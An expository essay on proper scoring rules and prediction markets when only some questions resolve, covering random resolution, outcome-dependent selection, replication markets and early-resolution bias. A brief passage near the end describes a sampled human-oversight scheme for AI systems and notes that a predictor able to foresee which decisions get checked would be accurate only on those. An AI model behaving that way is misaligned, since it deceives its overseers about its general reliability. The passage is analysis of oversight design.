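# Proper scoring rules and decision markets when only some questions ever resolve

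## Scoring a forecast, and three ways its question can go unresolved

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Meteorologists use such rules to grade weather forecasts, and experimental economists use them to pay people for stating their beliefs. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But a forecast can't be scored this way unless someone learns the outcome. Nobody learns how a rejected job candidate would have performed, and a funder who collects forecasts about a thousand experiments may have the money to repeat only twenty. Whether honest forecasts still get the best expected score in such settings depends on what determines which questions get answers. The problem is most severe in a decision market, where traders forecast what would follow from each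 of several possible actions and someone uses the forecasts to pick one, because only the chosen action produces a result.

The theory grew out of weather forecasting. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke began issuing forecasts with rough probabilities in Western Australia in 1905, and E. B. Garriott objected from the United States that the public wanted its forecasts "concisely and in unequivocal terms". Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness for forecasts. The computer scientist John McCarthy took up the incentive side in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the first problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he tells you his actual subjective probabilities.

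### Belief, report and expected score

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster holds a belief q, the probability they privately give to yes, and states a report p, which may or may not equal q. Once the answer comes in, the forecaster earns a score: S(p, 1) if it is yes, S(p, 0) if it is no. Higher is better. At the time of reporting the forecaster can only weigh the two possible scores by their own belief, which gives the expected score

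S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can be useless. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying an expert $5 whatever they report, so that an honest report earns as much as any other but no more.

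A scoring rule can look reasonable and still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability p of yes earns p dollars if the answer is yes and 1 − p dollars if it is no, so the payment equals the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars from reporting 0.7, but 0.70 dollars from reporting 1. The expected payment is linear in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the belief is exactly one half. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the linear score also fails for forecasts of continuous quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal".

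All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Someone who dislikes risk, or who has a financial stake in the answer, may report something other than their true belief even under a strictly proper rule. There are partial remedies, such as paying in lottery tickets, which deals with risk aversion, at least in theory. The need for an answer is harder to avoid. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explicitly assumes that someone can eventually verify the values "with little controversy".

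### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is minus the squared distance between the report and the answer:

S(p, 1) = −(1 − p)², S(p, 0) = −p².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores −1. (Brier's rule often appears as a loss, without the minus sign, in which case lower is better.) The expected score of a report p under a belief q is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Differentiating with respect to p gives

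2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p).

The derivative is positive when p is below q, negative when p is above it, and zero only at p = q. So the expected score has a single peak, at the honest report, and the Brier score is strictly proper. The height of the peak is −q(1 − q). Subtract the expected score of any other report from that and the terms collapse to

−q(1 − q) + q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)².

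A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 expects a score of −0.25 instead of −0.21. The loss from misreporting is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between belief and report. Some versions of the score add the squared errors for yes and no, which doubles both the scores and the loss, so *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) lists the loss as 2(p − q)².

Under this rule, shading a report by one percentage point worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. If the forecaster also gains a side benefit of b per unit of probability reported, the best report is q + b/2 (or 1, if that is smaller), so any side benefit moves a forecaster with a belief below 1 away from the truth. A strictly proper rule guarantees that honesty is optimal only when nothing but the score is at stake. Influence over which questions get scored can give the forecaster another incentive.

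The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: ln p for yes and ln(1 − p) for no. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with derivative

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

which again changes sign only at p = q. The expected loss from misreporting is now q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9 it comes to about 0.15. The big practical difference from the Brier score is at the extremes. A forecaster who reports 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no one can collect an infinite payment. Chen and colleagues leave the logarithmic score out of their formal definition for that reason. It has a point in its favour too: Hanson notes that no other rule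 can both reward a forecaster and evaluate them by standard likelihood methods.

Under either rule, multiplying all scores by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the best report, as Border points out. This helps when participation is voluntary. Nobody would volunteer to be paid their Brier score in dollars, since Brier scores are never above zero. But if 0.25 is added to each score, an honest forecaster expects 0.25 − q(1 − q), which is never negative.

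Many other proper rules exist, and an easy way to build one is to start from a decision. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that this works for almost any decision problem. The decision maker acts as if the report were true, and the forecaster receives the resulting payoff. In an example from Wang and Yu, a traveller can ride, which is worth 4 in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. Walking is better when the chance of snow is below three quarters. If the forecaster receives the traveller's payoff, the rule is proper because the forecaster cannot expect to gain by misreporting the chance of snow, but it is not strictly proper because reports of 0.1 and 0.6 both lead the traveller to walk and so earn the same payoff.

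Apart from some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downward, and every convex function yields a proper rule. For yes-or-no questions, a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope G′(p), gives the rule S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p). The expected score of a report p under a belief q is then G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), which is the height at q of the line that touches the graph at p. A convex graph lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the honest report, p = q, has an expected score at least as high as any other. The vertical gap at q between the graph and the tangent is the expected loss from misreporting. The Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). McCarthy stated a version of this theorem in 1956 without a full proof, and he reported that Andrew Gleason found an error in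 the paper affecting the case of two possible outcomes. Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability, and Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a proof the same year. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the complete characterization to the 2007 journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper.

### Paying traders for improvement

A scoring rule works on one forecaster at a time. Ask ten people and you get ten numbers, with no good general recipe for merging them. Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule. The market always shows a current forecast, beginning with one that the sponsor sets. Anyone may replace it, and once the answer is known each trader receives the score of their own report minus the score of the report they replaced:

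payment = S(new report, outcome) − S(previous report, outcome).

Suppose the market stands at 0.5 and a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 moves it to 0.7. Under Brier scoring, the trader gains 0.16 if the answer is yes and loses 0.24 if it is no, an average gain of 0.04 by the trader's own belief. Because traders can lose money, each must deposit enough to cover the worst outcome. The sponsor's total payment stays modest however many people trade, because each trader in effect pays off the previous one. The intermediate scores cancel, and the sponsor owes only the score of the last report minus the score of the opening one.

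Market scoring rules preserve the underlying rule's incentive for honesty because a trader cannot change the previous report. The score subtracted for that report is therefore fixed, and the trader maximizes the difference by maximizing their own score. But this argument covers only one trade at a time. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes market scoring rules as "myopically incentive compatible", meaning that honest reporting is optimal for myopic traders, who ignore how their reports affect their profits from later trades.

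A less myopic trader can bluff. The same trader, who believes 0.7 and finds the market at 0.5, now pushes it *down* to 0.3 and expects to lose 0.12 on that move. If a second trader takes the fall as new information and lowers the forecast to 0.1, the first trader can then raise it to 0.7 for an expected gain of 0.36. The first trader's two moves have a combined expected profit of 0.24, six times that of honest trading, and most of it comes at the second trader's expense. If nobody had traded in between, the two moves would have earned the same 0.04 as an honest report. Bluffing is therefore more profitable than honesty only if it misleads another trader, and a wary trader might not be misled.

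### Three ways a question can go unresolved

Every calculation so far has assumed that the answer arrives. Call a question resolved when its answer becomes known and the forecast gets its score, and write π for the resolution probability, the chance that this happens to a given question. Suppose an unresolved question pays nothing. In general π might depend on the answer, on the report, or on both, so write π(1, p) for the chance of resolution when the answer is yes and the report is p, and π(0, p) for the chance when the answer is no. The forecaster's expected payment becomes

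q · π(1, p) · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · π(0, p) · S(p, 0).

This is the earlier expected score with an extra factor in each term. The effect of these factors on the incentive to report honestly depends on where they come from.

**Resolution by lot.** A teacher has pupils write down a probability for each of fifty true-or-false statements, then draws five numbers out of a hat and marks only those statements. Each statement has the same chance of being marked, π = 1/10. This is the simplest case of independent resolution, in which, given what the forecaster knows, whether a question resolves depends on neither its answer nor the report. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients drop out of a study before it ends. Dawid and Musio describe a score for survival times that remains proper despite these dropouts, as long as they are "non-informative", which roughly means that dropping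 out carries no extra information about how long the patient would have survived.

**Resolution that depends on the answer.** A mechanic privately records, for each car that leaves the garage with a worn belt, the probability that the belt will snap within the year. Drivers whose belts snap usually come back, but most drivers whose belts hold don't, so the mechanic never learns their outcomes. Here π might be 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. The mechanic's forecasts don't affect who returns, but snapped belts are overrepresented among the outcomes the mechanic sees.

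**Resolution that depends on the report.** A visitor asks a friend how likely they are to enjoy each of two restaurants, eats at the one with the higher probability, and never finds out about the other. The friend's report now sets π to 1 for the chosen restaurant and 0 for the other. A friend who wants to look like a good judge can try to be accurate, but can also steer the visitor towards the restaurant where accuracy will show best. Decision markets have the same structure, with more people and more money involved.

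The convention that unresolved questions score zero matters in some of these settings but not in others. The teacher could give a fixed mark for every statement left in the hat without changing any pupil's best report, since no pupil can affect how many statements stay there. In the restaurant case, a payment for the untried place would give the friend another reason to steer the choice.

It is not always obvious which case a real project belongs to. Wang and Yu mention the SCORE program, which asked hundreds of researchers how likely each of 3,000 studies was to replicate, though only a small fraction would ever be tested. If the organizers choose the studies to test at random, resolution is by lot. If they test studies whose data are easy to obtain, and careful authors both share their data and get sounder results, resolution depends on the answer. If they test the studies with forecasts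 closest to fifty-fifty, forecasters can affect which studies get tested by changing their own forecasts.

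## Why honesty survives when questions are resolved by lot

The teacher who marks only five of the fifty statements, drawn from a hat, gives the pupils no reason to change any of their answers. The proof is short. Let c be the amount a forecaster receives when a question stays unresolved. It may be zero, but it must not depend on the report. If neither the answer nor the report affects the draw, the question resolves with the same probability π in every case, and a forecaster with belief q who reports p expects

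q · [π · S(p, 1) + (1 − π) · c] + (1 − q) · [π · S(p, 0) + (1 − π) · c] = π · S(p, q) + (1 − π) · c.

The report appears on the right-hand side only in S(p, q), the expected score the forecaster would have if the question were certain to resolve. As long as π is above zero, even if it is only one in a thousand, multiplying that score by π and adding (1 − π)c doesn't change which report maximizes it. So the honest report is still best under any proper rule, and still the only best report under a strictly proper one. The same is true for a myopic trader under a market scoring rule, because the trader's payment is the difference between two scores and its expected value is also multiplied by π.

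Questions can have different chances of being resolved. If question i resolves with probability πᵢ, the expected total over all questions is the sum of the terms πᵢ · S(pᵢ, qᵢ), plus a constant. Each report appears in only one term, so the forecaster can't do better than to be honest on every question, whether its chance of resolving is 50% or 1%. The draws can also affect each other. If a teacher draws exactly five statements to mark, drawing one makes each of the others less likely to be marked, but the expected total is still the sum of the expected marks. The proof would fail if a pupil's report on one statement could change the chance of marking another.

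### What the forecaster has to believe about the draw

The exact condition is

Pr(resolved | answer, report, what the forecaster knows) = Pr(resolved | what the forecaster knows) = π.

Given everything the forecaster knows when making the report, learning the answer should not change their estimate of the chance that the question will be resolved. That estimate should also be the same whatever they report.

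Honest reporting can still be optimal when there is some correlation between answers and resolution. Suppose a funder reruns half of its psychology studies and a tenth of its economics studies, picking at random within each field, and suppose psychology findings fail more often. Across the whole collection, the studies picked for a rerun are more likely to fail than the others. But the forecaster knows each study's field, and within each field the draw is unrelated to the answer, so the forecaster should still report honestly.

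Extra knowledge can also remove the incentive to be honest. A pupil who has seen the teacher's five numbers knows that π is 1 for those statements and 0 for the other 45. The pupil's answers on the 45 don't affect the score, so honest answers there earn no more than writing 0.5 for all of them.

The proof uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so honesty depends on how forecasters think the organizers choose questions. Chen and colleagues make the same point about decision markets, where it is enough for experts to believe that they will receive proper scores. An organizer who runs a perfect lottery can still get distorted forecasts from people who suspect that the shakiest studies always end up in the sample. A public draw after the forecasts close would help. Forecasters don't have to know π, though. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or 10% can treat it as 6%, provided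 they believe the question's answer is independent of which figure is right.

### Smaller chances, smaller stakes

When questions are resolved by lot, the honest report still has the highest expected score, but by a smaller margin. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.04 if the question always resolves, but by only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 if the probability of resolution, π, is 0.05.

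A low probability of resolution, π, matters mainly when forecasters care about something besides the score. For example, a forecaster whose friend wrote the study and would like a high number might gain a side benefit of b per unit of probability reported. A forecaster who believes q and reports p then maximizes −π(p − q)² + bp. The best report is q + b/(2π), capped at 1, compared with q + b/2 when the question always resolves. With b = 0.02, a forecaster who believes 0.7 would report 0.71 if the question always resolves, but 0.90 if π = 0.05.

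The organizer can correct this with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each score by the chance of observing it. At π = 0.05, each resolved question's score is multiplied by 20. The forecaster's expected payment is then π · S(p, q)/π = S(p, q), the ordinary expected score, and the expected loss from reporting 0.9 returns to 0.04.

Weighting makes the score noisier. The weighted score is S/π with probability π and zero otherwise, so its mean is still E(S), but its second moment (the average of its square) is π · E(S²)/π² = E(S²)/π, which grows as π shrinks. An honest forecaster with a belief of 0.7 scores −0.09 if the answer is yes and −0.49 if it is no, so E(S²) is about 0.078 when the question always resolves. At π = 0.05, the second moment of the weighted score is about 1.55.

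| Belief of 0.7, Brier rule | Always resolved | π = 0.05, unweighted | π = 0.05, scores × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from reporting 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Best report with a side benefit of 0.02 per unit | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of an honest forecaster's score | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| Worst possible score | −1 | −1 | −20 |

An organizer can remove some of the noise without resolving more questions by adding 0.25 to every Brier score before weighting. This brings the scores closer to zero and lowers the standard deviation in the last column from 1.23 to 0.84. The rest of the noise comes from having few answers.

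In a market, weighting also ties up money. With scores multiplied by twenty, a trader who moves a Brier market from 0.5 to 0.7 must deposit 4.8 instead of 0.24, even though there is a 95% chance that the trader will neither gain nor lose anything. The sponsor saves the cost of finding out the answers to unresolved questions, but doesn't save on prizes. If 300 markets open at 0.5 and exactly 15 of them resolve, the sponsor can owe at most 15 × 20 × 0.25 = 75, the same as if all 300 had resolved at ordinary stakes.

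Even without weights, a small number of resolved questions makes it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Aldous (2019) writes a contestant's tournament score as the sum of an irreducible randomness that all contestants share, the contestant's own squared errors, and chance variation that averages to zero. Suppose 300 unrelated questions each have a true probability of 0.7, and one contestant honestly reports 0.7 on all of them while another exaggerates and reports 0.9. If all 300 resolve, the honest contestant almost always scores better. If a lottery resolves only 15, honesty still maximizes the expected score, but the exaggerator wins outright about 13% of the time and ties another 17%.

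### Effort and the overworked teaching assistant

So far we have assumed that the forecaster already has a belief, but in practice someone has to read the study first. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, and an hour's reading would move the belief to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. Reading raises the expected Brier score from −0.25 to −0.21, a gain of 0.04. If the forecaster would give up 0.01 of expected score to avoid the hour's reading, then reading is worthwhile when the question always resolves, but not when π is 0.05, because the expected gain falls to 0.002. The forecaster will then skip the reading and report an honest but uninformative 0.5.

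Forecasters also misdirect their effort when some questions are more likely to be resolved than others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's midterm. If the assistant is more likely to pick some questions than others, students will spend their time on those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being picked and dividing the mark on the picked question by that chance.

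Suppose the midterm has two questions. The assistant grades the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and an hour of study adds five marks to either. Without weights, the hour is worth four expected marks on the first question and one on the second. With weights of 1.25 and 5, it is worth five expected marks whichever question the student studies. The expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

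The analogy is about effort rather than honesty. If the questions asked for probabilities, students taking the unweighted exam would have no reason to misstate their beliefs about the second question, but they wouldn't bother to form good ones. An organizer who cares only about honesty can therefore leave out the weights, but one who wants people to work on questions that are unlikely to be resolved needs them.

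### Forecasters who dislike risk

Inverse-probability weighting assumes risk-neutral forecasters, who would as soon have a 5% chance of $20 as a certain dollar. Most people wouldn't.

Resolving a question by lot preserves the report that the forecaster would have made anyway, honest or not, at least for someone who maximizes expected utility on a single question. Suppose a forecaster will receive one dollar minus the squared error of the report, and values money by its square root, so that four dollars feel only twice as good as one. With a belief of 0.7, the best report is about 0.65, because moving towards the middle evens out the two possible payments. If the question resolves only with probability π, the expected utility from the scored payment is multiplied by π for every report, so the best report is still 0.65. Raising the payments by a factor of twenty may change the report, since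 people who don't mind risking one dollar may be more careful with twenty.

A cautious forecaster who is paid for all of several questions can use one report to insure another, for example by shading two forecasts so that a loss on one tends to come with a gain on the other. Experimental economists have the same problem whenever a subject makes a series of choices for money. Many of them roll a die at the end and pay only for the task that comes up, which, with k tasks, is resolution by lot with π = 1/k.

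In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014) call paying subjects for one randomly chosen task "random problem selection". They list wealth effects, portfolio effects and hedging among the reasons subjects might not choose their true favourite in each task. The working-paper version proves that, if the only assumption is monotonicity, random problem selection is essentially the only payment method under which subjects always choose their true favourites. Monotonicity roughly means that a subject who prefers A to B would also prefer a die roll that pays A on a one to an otherwise identical roll that pays B on a one. It doesn't require risk neutrality. Paying for every task requires a different assumption, "no complementarities at the top", meaning that the best bundle of payments consists of the favourite from each task.

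Real people can violate monotonicity, even though it sounds hard to object to. Someone offered $20 for certain or a three-in-four chance of $30 may well take the $20 because they like being certain. If this is one of two tasks and a coin toss decides which one pays, the overall choice is between a 50% chance of $20 and a 37.5% chance of $30. Neither option is certain any more, so the same person may switch to the $30. A subject who treats each task as if it were the only one won't switch, so the method depends partly on how people think about the experiment.

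Random task payment removes the temptation to hedge between questions, but not a forecaster's caution on any single question. The forecaster who reports 0.65 out of caution would do so whichever question is drawn. Paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize addresses that caution and can be combined with random task payment. The drawback of random task payment is that it dilutes the incentive on each question. With 300 questions and one draw, each report has a one-in-300 chance of affecting the payment.

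### Replication markets

The SCORE program, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried resolution by lot on a large scale. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for monthly rounds of about 300 social science claims. Replications, or new studies of the same claims, would eventually test about 5% of them. A comment on *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) quotes the organizers as promising that an independent team would "randomly choose about 200 for testing". If 200 of 3,000 claims are tested, π is roughly 0.07 and the matching weight is 15.

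According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the project also divided the work, with the Center coordinating the sampling and the replications and other teams gathering the human forecasts. This separation makes it harder for a trader to influence which claims are tested, or to believe they could.

Replications take years, and participants generally prefer to be paid sooner. In an opening round about overall replication rates, Gordon and colleagues held back the market's $4,320 until the results came in but paid $960 in survey prizes earlier. They scored the survey with surrogate scoring, which builds a noisy substitute for the answer from other participants' forecasts and then corrects for its estimated error. Each of the top six participants received $80, with smaller prizes down to 24th place. Paying by rank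 departs from the theory, because a participant who wants a place in the top six isn't trying to maximize an expected score. Since finishing 25th pays no more than finishing last, a participant can benefit from making a few bold forecasts.

The papers replicated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) were only partly chosen at random. Random selection produced a pool of 1,500 papers eligible for replication, but a study was redone only if somebody had the money, equipment and interest to do it. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24.6% of the eligible papers but 35.4% of the completed ones, while political science fell from 14.1% to 9.1%. Tyner and colleagues warn of "potential selection effects".

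The shift towards psychology need not have weakened the incentive to report honestly, since forecasters could see each paper's field. A preference for cheap online experiments would not have weakened it either, since anyone could identify those from the paper. Selection on something forecasters could not see is more worrying, for example if careful authors were quicker to hand over their materials. The forecast with the best expected score would then have been higher than the forecaster's true belief. In general, the direction and size of the gap depend on how the answer affects the chance of resolution. The published figures on fields don't show whether any such selection happened.

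The forecasts were fairly accurate. Participants in the opening survey expected 49% of claims to replicate on average, and 49.3% of the tested papers did. That match is less impressive because 49% was also close to the rate in earlier replication projects. Participants also expected the rate to climb from 43% for papers from 2009–2010 to 55% for those from 2017–2018, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant effect of publication year.

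Mody and colleagues compared forecasts for individual claims with 37 high-powered replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The Replication Markets team classified 73% correctly, with a standard error of about seven percentage points because there were only 37 cases. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, the forecasts had about a 76% chance of ranking them in the right order. Although there were three thousand forecasts, the 37 outcomes are enough to show that the forecasters had some skill, but too few to measure it precisely.

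### Forecasting what a judge would say

Some questions will never be settled by an event, but a trusted person could answer them given enough time. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018), Ozzie Gooen proposes a way to make that person's time go further. In his main example, a reviewer named Samantha rates research papers from 1 to 10. Her reviews are excellent but slow. Other people forecast her ratings for a batch of 100 papers, and at the end of the month she reviews ten of them, chosen at random. Readers get a forecast for all 100. Since she reviews so few, she could spend 40 hours on each paper instead of four.

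Gooen also considers letting the judge choose which forecasts to check. She would spend her time on the most doubtful ones, but forecasters might then concentrate on the papers they expect her to pick. Another option is to raise the chance of review for papers where a better forecast would be worth more, so that forecasters work harder on those. This deliberately uses the unequal attention seen among students in the midterm example, and full inverse-probability weighting would cancel it. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest if the chances depend on the paper's importance and not on the forecasts.

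Forecasters in such a scheme have a reason to be honest about the rating they expect from Samantha, which may differ from the paper's quality. If she is biased toward elegant mathematics, the forecasts will be too. Gooen would let forecasters write up arguments for her to read, and notes that this could bias her. A forecaster who can persuade her can move her rating toward a forecast that would otherwise have been wrong, and drawing the papers at random does not prevent that.

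In at least one small live trial, Kleros, which runs an online arbitration service, opened a market on how its chief technology officer would rate 16 films, and he evaluated five of them, according to Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*. If a lottery picked the five, each film had a π of 5/16, and the matching weight is only 3.2.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made similar proposals with a machine as the forecaster. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), he suggests that a trusted moderator judge a limited number of comments on a forum while a model learns to predict the moderator's verdict on the rest, partly from other users' votes. A fair lottery would prevent users from influencing which of the posted comments the moderator judges, but they could still influence the pool by posting comments themselves. Someone could flood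 the forum with obvious rubbish, vote against it, and build up a record of agreeing with the moderator.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, part of Christiano's writings on AI control, describes a scheme with π close to zero. An autonomous system flips a biased coin before each decision and consults a human only if it comes up heads, with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Whatever the coin shows, the system predicts what the human would have told it and acts on the prediction. One person could then oversee a great many decisions and spend hours on each one they see. Christiano argues against setting π to zero because an overseer who steps in once a century may forget how to do the job, and a weak predictor needs regular examples to learn from. The scheme also assumes that the predictor can't foresee the coin. If it could, then like the pupil who has peeked at the teacher's numbers, it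 would have a reason to be accurate only on the decisions that go to the human, about one in 100,000.

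## What happens when the answer affects whether a question resolves

The mechanic from the first section hears back from nine in ten drivers whose belts snapped but from only two in ten whose belts held. Suppose someone gives the mechanic a Brier score for each reported outcome. Honest forecasts then score worse, on average, than forecasts that exaggerate the risk of a snapped belt, and a short formula gives the amount of exaggeration with the best average score.

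### The tilted belief

Write w(1) for the chance that a question resolves if its answer is yes, and w(0) for the chance if its answer is no. The report has no effect on either, so the expected payment from the first section becomes

q · w(1) · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · w(0) · S(p, 0).

The multipliers q · w(1) and (1 − q) · w(0) don't add up to one. They add up to W, the overall chance that the question resolves. Taking W out as a common factor leaves

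W · [q\* · S(p, 1) + (1 − q\*) · S(p, 0)], where q\* = q · w(1) / W.

The bracket is the ordinary expected score of someone whose belief is q\*. Since the report can't change W, the best report under any proper rule is q\*, the tilted belief. If the question has more than two possible answers, the same steps give a best report for each answer y of w(y)q(y), the probability of y times the chance of scoring that answer, rescaled so that the results add up to one.

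Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of yes on a question that always resolves if the answer is yes but only half the time if it is no. The forecaster's probability of yes, given that the question resolves, is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.46 instead of the honest 0.3 raises the expected score from −0.179 to −0.162.

By Bayes' rule, q\* is also the forecaster's probability of yes given that the question resolves. So the scoring rule still elicits an honest probability, but it answers a different question from the one the forecaster was asked. The mechanic's best report is the probability that the belt snapped, given that the driver comes back.

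Only the ratio of w(1) to w(0) matters, because it multiplies the odds of yes. The mechanic's ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.

| True belief | Best report if a yes is twice as likely to resolve as a no | 4.5 times as likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

If a question never resolves when the answer is no, the best report is 1 whatever the forecaster believes. Otherwise, a reader who knows the ratio can undo the tilt. A report of 0.46 means odds of 6 to 7, and halving them gives 3 to 7, which is the original 0.3. But this works only if the forecaster tilted the report. Applying the same correction to an honest report of 0.3 gives 0.18.

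Even forecasters who never think about incentives can look miscalibrated when the answer affects whether a question resolves. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In the example above, 46% of an honest and perfectly calibrated forecaster's *resolved* 30% questions will come out yes, so anyone who checks only the resolved questions will conclude that the forecasts were too low.

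### The forecaster's dilemma

People who grade forecasts of storms and recessions met this problem because the public asks about forecasts mainly after a disaster. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) discusses the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

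Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) give the general formula in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. As Lerch and colleagues present it, multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper, and the best forecast becomes the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. For example, scoring only extreme outcomes gives a weight of one to outcomes above some threshold and zero to those below it, so a forecaster does best by putting all their probability above the threshold.

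Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5, which was 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all cases, the informed forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist had 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12, and also did better under the logarithmic score. This reversal requires fairly unpredictable outcomes. The informed forecaster did better even on the largest outcomes when the predictable part accounted for most of the variation.

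The censored likelihood score is one proper way to emphasize extremes. When the outcome is extreme, it gives a forecast its usual logarithmic score. On an ordinary day, it uses the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to ordinary outcomes, so a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of extremes loses points. This score put the informed forecaster back in first place, but it requires someone to record the ordinary days too. For a yes-or-no question, it is the same as the usual logarithmic score, which needs the noes as well as the yeses, so it doesn't help a mechanic whose customers don't come back.

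A subtler version of the mistake can occur even when every outcome is recorded. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average daily sales of 10,000 items. Any sensible forecast of average sales is above zero, so every forecast for an item that sold nothing yesterday was too high. Even a perfect forecaster would fail a check of only those items. Tichy recommends grouping items by their forecasts instead and comparing each group's average sales with its average forecast. This is sound advice when the records are complete. When they aren't, grouping by forecast doesn't remove the bias, since 46% of the recorded outcomes in the group of 30% forecasts will still be yes.

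### Questions that can resolve early

Many forecasting questions have the form "Will X happen by 2030?" Such a question resolves yes as soon as X happens, but it can't resolve no until 2030 is over, so any question that resolves before then resolves yes.

Suppose a website opens 1,000 such questions, each with a five-year deadline and a 30% chance of yes, spread evenly over the five years. After one year, 60 questions have resolved, all of them yes. After four years, 240 have resolved, still all yes. By the deadline, 300 have resolved yes and the other 700 resolve no, so the 30% forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But anyone who checked them before the deadline would have found that every resolved question had resolved yes.

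Real datasets mix these questions with others whose deadlines have passed, so the distortion is smaller and harder to notice. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, first simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The forecasts looked too low at each of nine dates before the last deadline, and looked right only once all the deadlines had passed.

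Lehmann then studied Metaculus, a website where users build a reputation by forecasting. The data covered every resolved yes-or-no question available in August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 questions. Only 35 of the questions, or 1.7%, had a scheduled resolution date after the data were collected. One was "Will the Taliban capture the Presidential Palace in Kabul by 2026-09-11?", which resolved years before its deadline. Including those 35 questions made yes outcomes 1.47 percentage points more frequent for a given forecast, a statistically significant difference.

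Lehmann points out that the direction of that shift was certain, because the 35 events were in the data only because they had happened. Its size, a point and a half, is plausible, since 35 extra yeses among 2,018 questions could raise the share of yeses by at most 1.7 points if each question counted equally. A shift of that size won't ruin most analyses, but it is large enough to matter when comparing two good forecasters. It would be larger in a dataset with more long-range questions.

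The wording of a question can reverse the bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. That question could resolve no at any time, but it couldn't resolve yes before 2026. Other questions can resolve early either way. A candidate for chief executive might get the job or die next month, so it isn't obvious whether the resolved questions lean toward yes or no.

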